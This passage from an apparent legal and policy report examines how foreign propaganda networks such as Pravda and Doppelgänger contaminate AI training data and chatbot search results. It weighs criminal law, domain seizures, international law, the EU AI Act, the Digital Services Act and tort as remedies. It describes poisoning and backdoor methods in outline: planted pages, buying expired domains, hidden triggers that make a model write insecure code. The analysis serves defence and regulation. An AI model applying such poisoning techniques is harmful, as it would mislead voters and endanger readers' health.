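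Intent may be the hardest element to prove. A campaign of planted pages about a particular election fits the definition well, but Hall was less sure that the law can, or should, deal with operations meant only to damage trust or cause division. In the lecture, Hall also raised the problem of remote harm, citing the 1794 treason trial of Thomas Hardy, whose barrister compared the prosecution's reasoning to the nursery rhyme in which a cow gores the dog that worried the cat that ate the rat. Contamination through training involves a chain at least as long, from the page to the crawl, the filters, the model, the answer and finally the voter. Prosecutors need not show that the whole chain occurred, but they would have to persuade a jury that the defendant intended it or knowingly risked it.

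In a more conventional case in May 2026, a jury convicted two men of assisting a foreign intelligence service by gathering information on Hong Kong dissidents in Britain. The jury could not reach verdicts on the foreign interference charges against either man, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *CPS secures convictions in Hong Kong unlawful surveillance case*. Both defendants lived in England, whereas Shevchenko's company is in Crimea and Dougan lives in Moscow.

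The offence could still matter without a trial, because the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to treat foreign interference material as a priority for removal. Hall doubted that companies could apply the test for foreign interference, because they would have to work out who created the material and whom it was meant to benefit.

### Seizing the Doppelgänger domains

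Governments can seize a domain name without having the suspect in court. On 4 September 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by the Russian operation Doppelgänger. *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* alleges that three Russian companies ran the operation under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration. Some of the sites, such as washingtonpost.pm, imitated real newspapers, while others posed as new media brands.

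The legal basis for the seizure was mainly how the domains were paid for. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent stated that people working for the operation had bought the domains from American registries or registrars. The United States had already sanctioned two of the companies involved, Social Design Agency and Structura, so the sellers had unwittingly supplied services to sanctioned firms. Sending money into the United States to promote a sanctions violation is money laundering, and the government may seize property involved in it. The affidavit gave trade mark counterfeiting as a secondary ground, but only for the domains that imitated real outlets, which were about half of the total by the count in CircleID's *A DNS Investigation of the 32 Doppelganger Websites*.

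The government therefore did not have to prove that any article was false, or that it had influenced a voter or a chatbot, which makes seizure attractive against contamination. But seizure depends on sanctions or some other offence, so it would not reach an unsanctioned contractor who invented a brand and paid for the domain honestly. Prosecutors might be able to reach TigerWeb through the American ban on exporting most services to Crimea. The ban dates from December 2014 and was in force when the five Western Pravda sites opened under ".com", an American-run domain.

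The Doppelgänger seizures did little to slow the operation. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified twelve replacement sites, most online within 24 hours. They used the old names with new endings such as ".cc" and ".so", carried over older articles and kept publishing at about the same rate. Nearly all used Namecheap, another American company, so the government could have seized them too, but only with a new warrant each time. The 32 seized domains were only part of the operation. The UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors* (October 2024) put the number of imitation sites alone at 120 or more.

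Sites seized in other cases could also return quickly at new addresses. In 2021 the United States took 36 Iranian-linked websites offline for sanctions violations, and several were back within hours under new addresses (Isenberg, 2021, *DOJ Seizes 36 Iranian-Linked Websites Associated with Disinformation*). After the FBI seized domains belonging to the Iranian hacking group Handala in March 2026, an expert quoted by Reuters said that moving the material to another domain would be "trivial" (Reuters, carried by Insurance Journal, 2026). For chatbots, a seizure probably helps most when they retrieve pages from the web, because they cannot fetch anything from a dead address and a new one has to rebuild its search ranking. A seizure does not remove the copies that Common Crawl has already archived.

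### When a state breaks international law

If a contractor's conduct counts as the state's own, the state may have broken international law. The most obvious rule is respect for sovereignty, but governments disagree about how it applies to computer networks. Kurosaki describes three camps. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access by one state to another's networks as a violation. Most Western and like-minded states see a violation only if there is physical damage, a loss of function or interference with the work of government. The British government does not accept that sovereignty is yet a binding rule of its own in cyberspace, and the American government has avoided a clear position.

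Kurosaki argues that the French and African approach, which prohibits unauthorised access itself, suits AI best because it applies from the moment of intrusion, and a backdoor may do no provable harm for years. This approach would help a state whose training servers had been hacked, but not against the Pravda sites or the purchase of expired domains, since neither involves unauthorised access.

The rule against intervention, which doesn't depend on access, forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Propaganda has usually fallen outside the rule because persuasion, even by lying, leaves people free to choose. In Case A, the false story about conscripts may embarrass the neighbouring government but doesn't force it to do anything. Some lawyers ask whether deception can itself be coercive, because deceived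 people cannot make an informed choice. This argument is most convincing where a lie removes the choice altogether, as when planted pages give the wrong election date and people who trust them miss the vote.

The African Union holds that an act of coercion is unlawful even if it fails, as CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* records. On that view, a victim state would not need to measure how many people had believed a chatbot.

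The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen asked in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They concluded that it might, if it designed the operation carefully, because legality depends on whether the attacker intends to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of a protected right. A government that wants to keep that option has a reason to oppose a stricter rule.

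A victim state might instead rely on due diligence, a state's duty to prevent others from using its territory to harm other countries. The victim would then not have to prove who ordered the pages. But the African Union's statement ties the duty to acts that violate the ban on intervention, so the victim would still have to show coercion. International law concentrates on the behaviour of states, so Bayer (2025), in *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, proposes dealing with political interference by private actors through states' positive obligations. These are duties to act as well as to refrain from acting.

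Whether the act was unlawful matters because a state may take countermeasures only in response to an unlawful act. Countermeasures are proportionate measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling the server that hosts the planted pages. If the original act was lawful, Kurosaki explains, the victim has only retorsion, meaning unfriendly but legal steps such as sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats, or a plea of necessity. Necessity requires a grave and imminent danger, which a state could hardly demonstrate from a backdoor that has not yet done anything.

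Samuel White notes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that the law of armed conflict can treat data poisoning as an attack during a war if the attacker could expect it to injure people. But the law does not apply to poisoning in peacetime, even if the harm comes after a war has begun. To fill this gap, White proposes falling back on the Martens Clause, which appeals to principles of humanity in cases that treaties do not cover, but he concedes that it would not supply clear rules.

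### Why victims can rarely sue a state

The injured reader in Case B might want to sue the state behind the planted pages for compensation. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act blocks such suits unless an exception applies. One exception covers personal injury in the United States, but under the "entire tort" rule, both the wrongful act and the injury must have occurred there. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland sued Ethiopia for infecting a home computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because, although the spyware had operated in Maryland, people abroad had programmed it and planned its use. The same reasoning would protect a state whose contractor uploads a false dosage in Simferopol, even if the reader follows it in Ohio. The exception also excludes claims based on misrepresentation or deceit, so the reader might lose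 even if the contractor had worked in Ohio.

In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China, which had not appeared in court, to pay Missouri about $24 billion over the Covid-19 pandemic. The judgment rested on the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, which an appeals court had allowed under a separate exception to state immunity for commercial activity. The appeals court had rejected the claims that China had let the virus spread and concealed the danger. The case may therefore not help plaintiffs who sue over propaganda, because a government that pays for propaganda is not obviously engaging in commercial activity. Missouri also has to find Chinese property that it can legally take, because most state property has its own protection from seizure.

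Private contractors have less protection than states. In 2021 a US appeals court refused immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company that argued it had acted for foreign governments. The reader in Case B could therefore try suing the contractor and might win by default, but collecting the money from a company in Crimea would be difficult.

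## Data duties on AI developers under the EU AI Act

A company that sells an AI model in Europe is far easier to regulate than a contractor in Crimea, but the stronger reason to impose duties on developers is that they control the training data. They choose which pages go into training, and nobody else knows which pages passed their filters. They also earn money from the resulting model, and they can drop a page before training, when that is still easy. A developer can exclude the Pravda sites without knowing who pays TigerWeb or what the client wants.

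The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its strictest data rules to high-risk AI systems, which are those used in listed sensitive fields such as hiring or medical devices. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, are the ones that learn from the open web, but the Act mostly requires their developers to produce documentation. Only the most powerful of these models carry further duties.

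### Strict data rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine where its training data came from and how it was prepared, look for gaps, and check for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose.

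The intended purpose limits the duty. A company that sells software for recommending medicine doses has to look for errors such as a planted page that gives a dangerous dose. False articles about the war in Ukraine hardly matter for software that ranks job applicants, unless they lead it to mark down Ukrainians.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave. Their developers must take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate the training data, which the article calls data poisoning. A backdoor planted in public text fits that description well. The word "unauthorised" could raise the same problem that prosecutors face under hacking laws, since the developer's own crawler fetched the page. But a regulator would have good reason to read the word broadly, because Article 15 protects users from fragile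 systems rather than punishing intruders. Mass publication of slanted opinion would be harder to call an attack.

Neither article covers an ordinary chatbot. The Act classifies a system by the use its provider intends, and the provider of a general chatbot doesn't offer it for dosing patients or ranking applicants. The list of high-risk uses also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but in Case A only the contractor who planted the story about conscripts intends this, and the contractor isn't the provider.

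A firm may also build a high-risk product on another developer's general-purpose model. The firm must then meet Article 10, although it never saw the web text the model learned from. Article 53 entitles it to information from the developer about the type and origin of the data and how it was filtered. That may help the firm choose between models, but the description is too general to reveal a planted page. The firm's practical safeguard is to test the finished product, for instance by checking any doses it recommends against a reliable reference.

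These rules do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The later date would apply to the dosing software if it counts as a medical device.

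### What Article 53 makes developers disclose

Article 53 has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It requires two documents relevant to contamination, one confidential and one public.

The confidential document is a technical file, which the developer must give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The required contents, listed in an annex to the Act, include where the training data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and any measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the maker of a chatbot model to report on contamination. But the developer only has to describe such measures, not take any, and the Act doesn't define an unsuitable source. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to keep the file unless their model is among the most powerful.

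Developers, including open-source developers, must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of this summary. The template covers every stage of training and requires developers to name large public datasets, describe other sources and list the main websites they crawled. The Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but also hoped that researchers would use the summaries to study the risks that come with the data.

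### Searching the summary for a contaminated domain

The list of domain names is the most useful part of the summary for a researcher checking whether a new model learned from the Pravda network. A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Most websites are small, so a Pravda domain with many thousands of articles could well make a large company's list, particularly as many of the network's sites share one parent domain and would count together. The developer may publish the list as a downloadable file, which a researcher could search in seconds.

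The search works only if the developer's own crawler, or one working on its behalf, collected the pages. Pages from Common Crawl belong in another part of the template, where the developer names the dataset, links to it and, if it used only a portion, describes in general terms how it chose that portion. A developer that relied entirely on Common Crawl would have no domain list to publish. The researcher could still look for Pravda articles in Common Crawl's public index, as DFRLab did. The index would show that the articles were available to the developer, but not whether the developer's filters had removed them.

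Smaller operations would escape notice even in a direct crawl, because the few hundred documents that can be enough for a backdoor would fit on a site far below the 10% cutoff. Text planted on a respectable site, such as an edit to Wikipedia, would be just as hard to find because the list would show only the domain. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest, but this is voluntary and meant for people whose protected works appear on the site, so a researcher looking for propaganda may get no reply.

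The template also requires developers to describe in general terms how they keep out illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Most propaganda is legal, but articles by RT are a harder case because the EU bans their distribution, though the ban probably does not extend to training on them.

The summary also does not have to cover retrieval. The Commission acknowledges that pages a chatbot fetches while answering may significantly influence the answer, but it lets developers decide whether to disclose them because Article 53 refers only to training. If exposure to Kremlin claims does come mainly through retrieval, even a perfect summary would miss much of the problem.

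As of 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 public summaries of training data and thought that 20 more were missing, not counting those for older models, which have until August 2027 to comply (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Its peer-reviewed study of the summaries, described in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, found them hard to access, vague and incomplete.

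Publishing more detail would help researchers, but it could also help people who plant material, because attackers could use a complete list of crawled domains to decide which expired addresses to buy. The confidential file may therefore be more useful against contamination, provided that the AI Office reads it. The Office does not intend to check whether a model learned from any particular work, and searching for planted pages would take at least as much effort.

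### California's disclosure law

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to the public since January 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of the training data under 12 headings, beginning with the sources or owners of the datasets, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Developers must also describe any cleaning or filtering. But the law requires nothing like the EU's list of domains, so a researcher looking for the Pravda sites would have even less to search.

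*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the first disclosures as vague. OpenAI's lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data and data from users and human labellers, a description that fits almost any large model. Orr also objects more broadly that a list of contents does not explain why a company included something or how anyone could contest the choice. This matters for contamination because a developer who knowingly kept a propaganda site to teach a model to recognise propaganda could publish the same summary as one who never noticed the site.

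The AI company xAI sued to block even this modest duty on constitutional grounds, arguing that the law forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels them to speak. Orr reports that a federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. If xAI won on the compelled speech argument, American legislators might struggle to require developers to publish anything about how they screen their data.

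### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as training the models behind the leading chatbots did. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

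On its face, the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough to require a developer to filter out planted material. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) states that the Act does not address "information-related risks and harms", but it relies on a 2023 source that predates the final text. The recitals, which explain the Act's aims without creating duties, now list harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content as examples of systemic risk.

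A developer could reasonably reply that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of these models, whereas a much weaker model would also repeat a false story from a planted page, perhaps more readily. The impact must also be significant for the EU as a whole. A sustained campaign before an election might meet that requirement, but the single story in Case A probably would not.

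The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

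Each of the Code's three chapters touches on contamination but does not fully address it. The transparency chapter's form for the technical file has a space for methods of detecting unsuitable sources. The examples it gives are illegal content and unlawfully processed personal data, and do not include propaganda or poisoned text.

The safety and security chapter requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means helping someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. The drafters evidently had in mind a model that persuades people itself. In a contamination campaign the model passes on a lie that someone else composed, but the effect on a large population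 could be the same, and a strict regulator could stretch the definition to cover it. The chapter also gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. A company needs that measure only if the risks it has found call for it, so a company that does not regard planted propaganda as a systemic risk has no duty to filter it.

The Code recommends checking training data for signs of tampering, and lists this among its security measures against insiders, such as an employee who alters the files. Most of the security commitments concern theft of the model. They would help against an intruder who rewrites the training data on the developer's servers, but would do little about false text that was already on the web when the developer collected it.

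The best precedent is in the copyright chapter, where signatories promise to keep their crawlers away from websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. Developers do not have to judge each page, because a public body has already judged the site. The Commission could ask signatories to make a similar commitment for the websites of sanctioned outlets. But the existing promise applies only to crawlers that signatories run or commission, so copies of those websites in Common Crawl would need a separate rule.

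Incident reporting would work better in Case B than in Case A. In Case B, the reader who follows the planted dose suffers serious harm to health, which counts as a serious incident. Under the Code, the developer has 15 days to report it after learning that the model was involved. The AI Office could then ask where the dose came from and warn other developers. In Case A, the false story about conscripts injures no one, so the developer would probably have nothing to report.

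### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

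On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions under Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how companies work with outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training summary (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

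In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. According to the letter, the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations. By early December the only publicly known enforcement was requests for information, and none of the reported questions concerned corrupted training data.

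### Vetting trillions of words

Developers can fairly object that nobody can fact-check trillions of words. Even a large team would disagree about many of the claims, and a filter strict enough to stop every falsehood would also remove history, satire and reporting about propaganda. No company could comply with a law that required a dataset free of falsehoods.

The Act doesn't require perfectly clean data even for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A duty for general-purpose models could follow the same pattern and require developers to make an effort to keep their data clean, rather than to guarantee that it is.

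Developers who already blacklist spam and adult sites could, with almost no extra work, add a few hundred domains that a public body has tied to covert campaigns. Operators can change addresses, so developers would have to update the list and follow redirects. They could also keep only one copy of an article that appears at many addresses. This would make flooding the web with copies less rewarding, because a thousand copies would then count for little more than one, though machine translation and rewording make copies harder to recognise. It would also remove repeated copies of news agencies' stories, but a model loses little by training on each story once.

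Other measures protect against other routes of attack. The publisher of a dataset that consists of links can include a digital fingerprint of each page, which lets the developer discard any page that has since changed. An attacker who bought an expired domain could no longer get new text into the training data, although the developer would also lose pages that their owners had innocently updated. For Wikipedia, a developer could train on versions that have stood for several weeks, so that volunteers have time to remove bad edits. Before release, the developer could ask the finished model about known false stories in several languages.

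Record-keeping may be the most useful measure, because no filter could have blocked the Pravda sites by name before VIGINUM exposed them. A developer that keeps a searchable record of its training pages can check it when a report like VIGINUM's appears, estimate how much of the exposed material the model was trained on, and exclude that material from future training. It can also answer the AI Office's questions precisely.

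Backdoors would still get through these precautions, because pages with an unknown trigger can look like ordinary text and testers cannot try every possible phrase. A developer could take every precaution and still sell a poisoned model without having done anything wrong. Whether it should then pay for the harm is a question for liability law.

Requiring only proportionate measures would answer the objection that developers could not comply, but the duty would still need a legal basis. For now, the AI Office could use its existing powers to ask each large developer how it detects unsuitable sources and whether it counts coordinated propaganda among them. The Commission could add the same questions to the public template, which it has promised to review in light of experience. It could not require answers about pages fetched through retrieval, but those may come under the Digital Services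 Act. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act to extend Article 10 to general-purpose models, and their latest amendment delayed Article 10 by at least a year even for the systems it already covers.

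## Treating chatbots as search engines under the Digital Services Act

Even perfect screening of training data does not cover the pages a chatbot fetches while it answers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the service that delivers the answer, which is where people encounter planted material, whether it came from the training data or from a page the chatbot just fetched. The provider can also change what users see within days, without retraining a model. Stanusch and colleagues, who tested chatbots on election questions, found signs that Microsoft had added a separate layer to Copilot in May 2024 to block answers about elections. Such a block can be added to an existing model, but it is crude because it also turns away voters who ask when the polls close.

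### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The DSA's heaviest duties apply only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), the first generative AI service to come under these duties. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

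The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

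Joan Barata, a law professor in Porto, told Tech Policy Press for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the Act's three main categories of intermediary. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University argued in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that intermediaries are supposed to be neutral carriers of other people's content, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text. The Commission's best reply is that a summary of web pages is one possible format for search results. A recital in the AI Act supports this reply by stating that chatbots that search the web and combine the results with their existing information may be providing a search engine.

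Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that calling ChatGPT a platform would have created a different problem, because it would have implied that the model's output is other people's material, for which platforms are protected from liability.

### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, until January 2027 according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. RSF's call for an investigation of OpenAI over sanctioned media therefore cannot yet be based on a breach of the new duties.

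Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks from the design of ChatGPT and its related systems, or from how people use it. The listed risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights and public health. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that this could be demanding for a company that often changes its models and features.

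Article 35 then requires OpenAI to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. An independent auditor chosen by OpenAI checks compliance each year and gives a positive or negative opinion.

Outside researchers also gain access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks and judge OpenAI's countermeasures. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. For contamination, this access could matter more than the audit, because researchers now have to infer what chatbots do from test questions they write themselves. A vetted team could request data on how often ChatGPT fetched Pravda pages for real users, in which languages, and how often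 it cited them.

If OpenAI breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The Commission might therefore need two years to penalise OpenAI for not blocking a planted story that it could have blocked in an afternoon.

### Planted pages as manipulation of the service

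Article 34(2), reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires providers to analyse how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects each risk. The Act's examples are fake accounts, bots and other deceptive or automated use. These fit a social network, where a manipulator has to open an account. The Pravda operators don't need a ChatGPT account, so OpenAI could argue that they are manipulating the web rather than its service.

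If that argument were right, the provision would hardly apply to search engines, which people have always manipulated from outside by publishing pages designed to rank well. The Act also introduces its examples with "including", so the list is not exhaustive. A campaign to feed planted pages to a chatbot very probably belongs in OpenAI's assessment.

The assessment also has to cover lawful material. Under Recital 84, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, providers should consider legal information that adds to systemic risks and pay particular attention to misleading content. OpenAI would not need to know who paid for the pages, but it would have to take account of differences between languages.

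In Case A, OpenAI could do the useful work before the story about conscripts exists, by testing ChatGPT in a dozen languages on false stories from earlier campaigns. One planted story may be too small to count as a systemic risk, but a search function that repeats whatever fills a data void is a weakness of the whole service, and anyone could exploit it in the week before an election. For Case B, OpenAI could run similar tests on medicine doses, since public health is on the Act's list of systemic risks.

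### What a countermeasure could look like

The DSA prescribes no measure against contamination, so OpenAI would have to design its own. The recitals suggest testing and adjusting algorithms, making authoritative sources more visible and cooperating with other providers. Developers can use domain lists and duplicate checks on training data, and OpenAI could apply them to search results as well. When only obscure sites report that an army has taken a village, ChatGPT could tell the user that it found no independent confirmation. Providers could also share the addresses of newly discovered sites, so that a site blocked by one provider does not keep supplying the others.

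Proving that a measure is effective is harder than adopting it. In GDI's small trial on Claude, the blocklist changed the search results much more than the answers. An auditor who checked only the links would have judged the blocklist effective. OpenAI would have to compare its chatbot's answers before and after adopting a measure.

The measure must also be proportionate, and the Act requires providers to give particular consideration to freedom of expression. A warning about a doubtful source interferes less with lawful speech than removing the source does, and users can still view the page.

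### Retrieved pages and trained-in claims

The scope of ChatGPT's designation is disputed. On the narrow reading, which Stan takes from reporting by Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election falls under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Users cannot easily tell which answers are covered, because search is triggered automatically. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites a figure of 46% for the share of queries that trigger a search. If the DSA covers only the answers that use search, OpenAI could shrink the regulated part of its service by having the model search less often.

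Lorente and Gardhouse read the Act's definition of a search engine broadly. They argue that excluding a model would put form over substance, because it stores knowledge in a way comparable to a search engine's index and meets the same need. This stretches the definition a long way, because a model that answers from its weights isn't searching any websites.

Vermeulen and Lemoine make a better argument from the duty to assess a service's "related systems". They think the chat function may be one. Even if it isn't, they say, Article 34 allows scrutiny of how the model is designed and used, from its training data to the ranking of its output. Their argument is persuasive for answers that involve a search, since the model also writes up the results and may add a claim it learned in training. It is weaker for conversations in which ChatGPT never searches.

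The Commission's designation could cover more than ChatGPT's search function. Bassini notes that it refers simply to "ChatGPT", although the user count came from the search function. The Commission may investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system", according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The DSA's recitals mention requests for training data, but only in connection with systems that moderate content, recommend it or place advertisements.

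If the broad reading prevails, OpenAI could deal with claims ChatGPT learned in training by making it search whenever a question relates to a known campaign, or by checking the draft answer before the user sees it.

### How the AI Act treats the same risks

OpenAI already has risk duties under the AI Act, which overlaps with the DSA. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, a model that a company embeds in a designated search engine or platform is subject to the DSA's risk rules. Regulators should then presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

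OpenAI could therefore argue that a proper DSA assessment of planted propaganda also satisfies Article 55 of the AI Act. But it would struggle to argue this alongside the narrow reading of the designation. If claims learned in training fall outside the DSA, they come under the exception to the presumption, and the AI Office can ask about them under the AI Act. The presumption also does not cover the public summary of training data, because the DSA has no corresponding duty.

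Backdoors probably also stay with the AI Act, since a hidden trigger that makes a model write insecure computer code, for example, has no obvious connection with search results. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns more generally that the two sets of duties do not correspond closely. The Digital Omnibus proposal could at least let one body handle these questions. According to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament, it would centralise in the AI Office the oversight of many AI systems embedded in very large search engines and platforms.

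### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Companies can also make more specific promises under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement that began in 2018 and became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025. Signatories choose which of its 43 commitments apply to their services. Under the most relevant commitment, on manipulative behaviour, they agree on which practices to prohibit and regularly review a list of the tactics that malicious actors use. They could add planting web pages for chatbots to that list without new legislation.

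disinfocode.eu's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* lists 42 signatories as of February 2025, but they do not include the main AI specialists, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Google, Microsoft and Meta also develop AI models, but Google signed for Search, YouTube and advertising, Microsoft for Bing and advertising, and Meta for its social networks and messaging services. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as signatories of a different code, which covers transparency about what AI systems produce and does not address what goes into them.

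Now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT, it has some means of persuading OpenAI to sign a code of conduct. Under recital 104 of the *Digital Services Act*, keeping to a code may count as an appropriate measure against a risk. If a provider refuses the Commission's invitation to take part without a proper explanation, that may count against the provider when the Commission decides whether it has broken the law. Signing would not prove that OpenAI complies with the Act, but its auditor could then check whether it had kept its promises.

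### Other chatbots and the hosts of planted pages

ChatGPT is the only stand-alone chatbot with these duties. Google Search and Bing are also designated, so the same risk rules cover their AI features. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Burges Salmon advises providers of other assistants that search the web to expect designation once their assistants approach 45 million users.

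A smaller chatbot can repeat the same planted page without having to assess the risk. Lowering the threshold would extend that duty to smaller chatbots, but compliance is expensive. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform, and few start-ups could pay even a fraction of that.

The companies that host planted pages have much lighter duties. Under Article 16 they must let people report illegal content. A host may become liable if it doesn't act promptly on a notice precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality. Hosts have no general duty to look for such content themselves.

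This system often fails even where the law is fairly clear. *Regulatory Challenges & Gaps in Addressing Systemic Platform Abuse*, by Sessa, Miguel Serrano and McNamee, reviews twelve incidents around elections in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic and Moldova. In Poland, researchers found 279 posts on X linked to Doppelgänger, whose operator is under EU sanctions. They reported posts through the channel that the DSA requires, and X replied that the posts broke no rules. YouTube left up a channel run by the sanctioned outlet Radio Belarus for months after researchers reported it.

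Hosts have a better excuse for not removing most propaganda. Sessa and colleagues found that the pro-Russian narratives in these incidents did not necessarily violate national law, EU law or the platforms' own terms. The story in Case A is false, but publishing a false story about a government's plans is legal in many countries. Even if a neighbouring country's embassy sent the host a precise, well-documented notice, the host could lawfully leave every page online.

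## Compensation through tort and product liability

If OpenAI breaks the Digital Services Act, any fine goes to the EU budget, not to the reader in Case B, who took a dangerous dose of medicine because a chatbot repeated a planted figure. A successful private claim would cover that reader's treatment and lost earnings. It could also uncover evidence that no regulator has requested, because a court can order a company to hand over its records of a particular answer. A judge who rules on whether the company was careful enough also has to say what care requires, which the AI Act leaves largely open for ordinary chatbots.

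The reader could argue either that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that it supplied a defective product, for which a manufacturer must pay even if it was careful.

### Negligence in Case B

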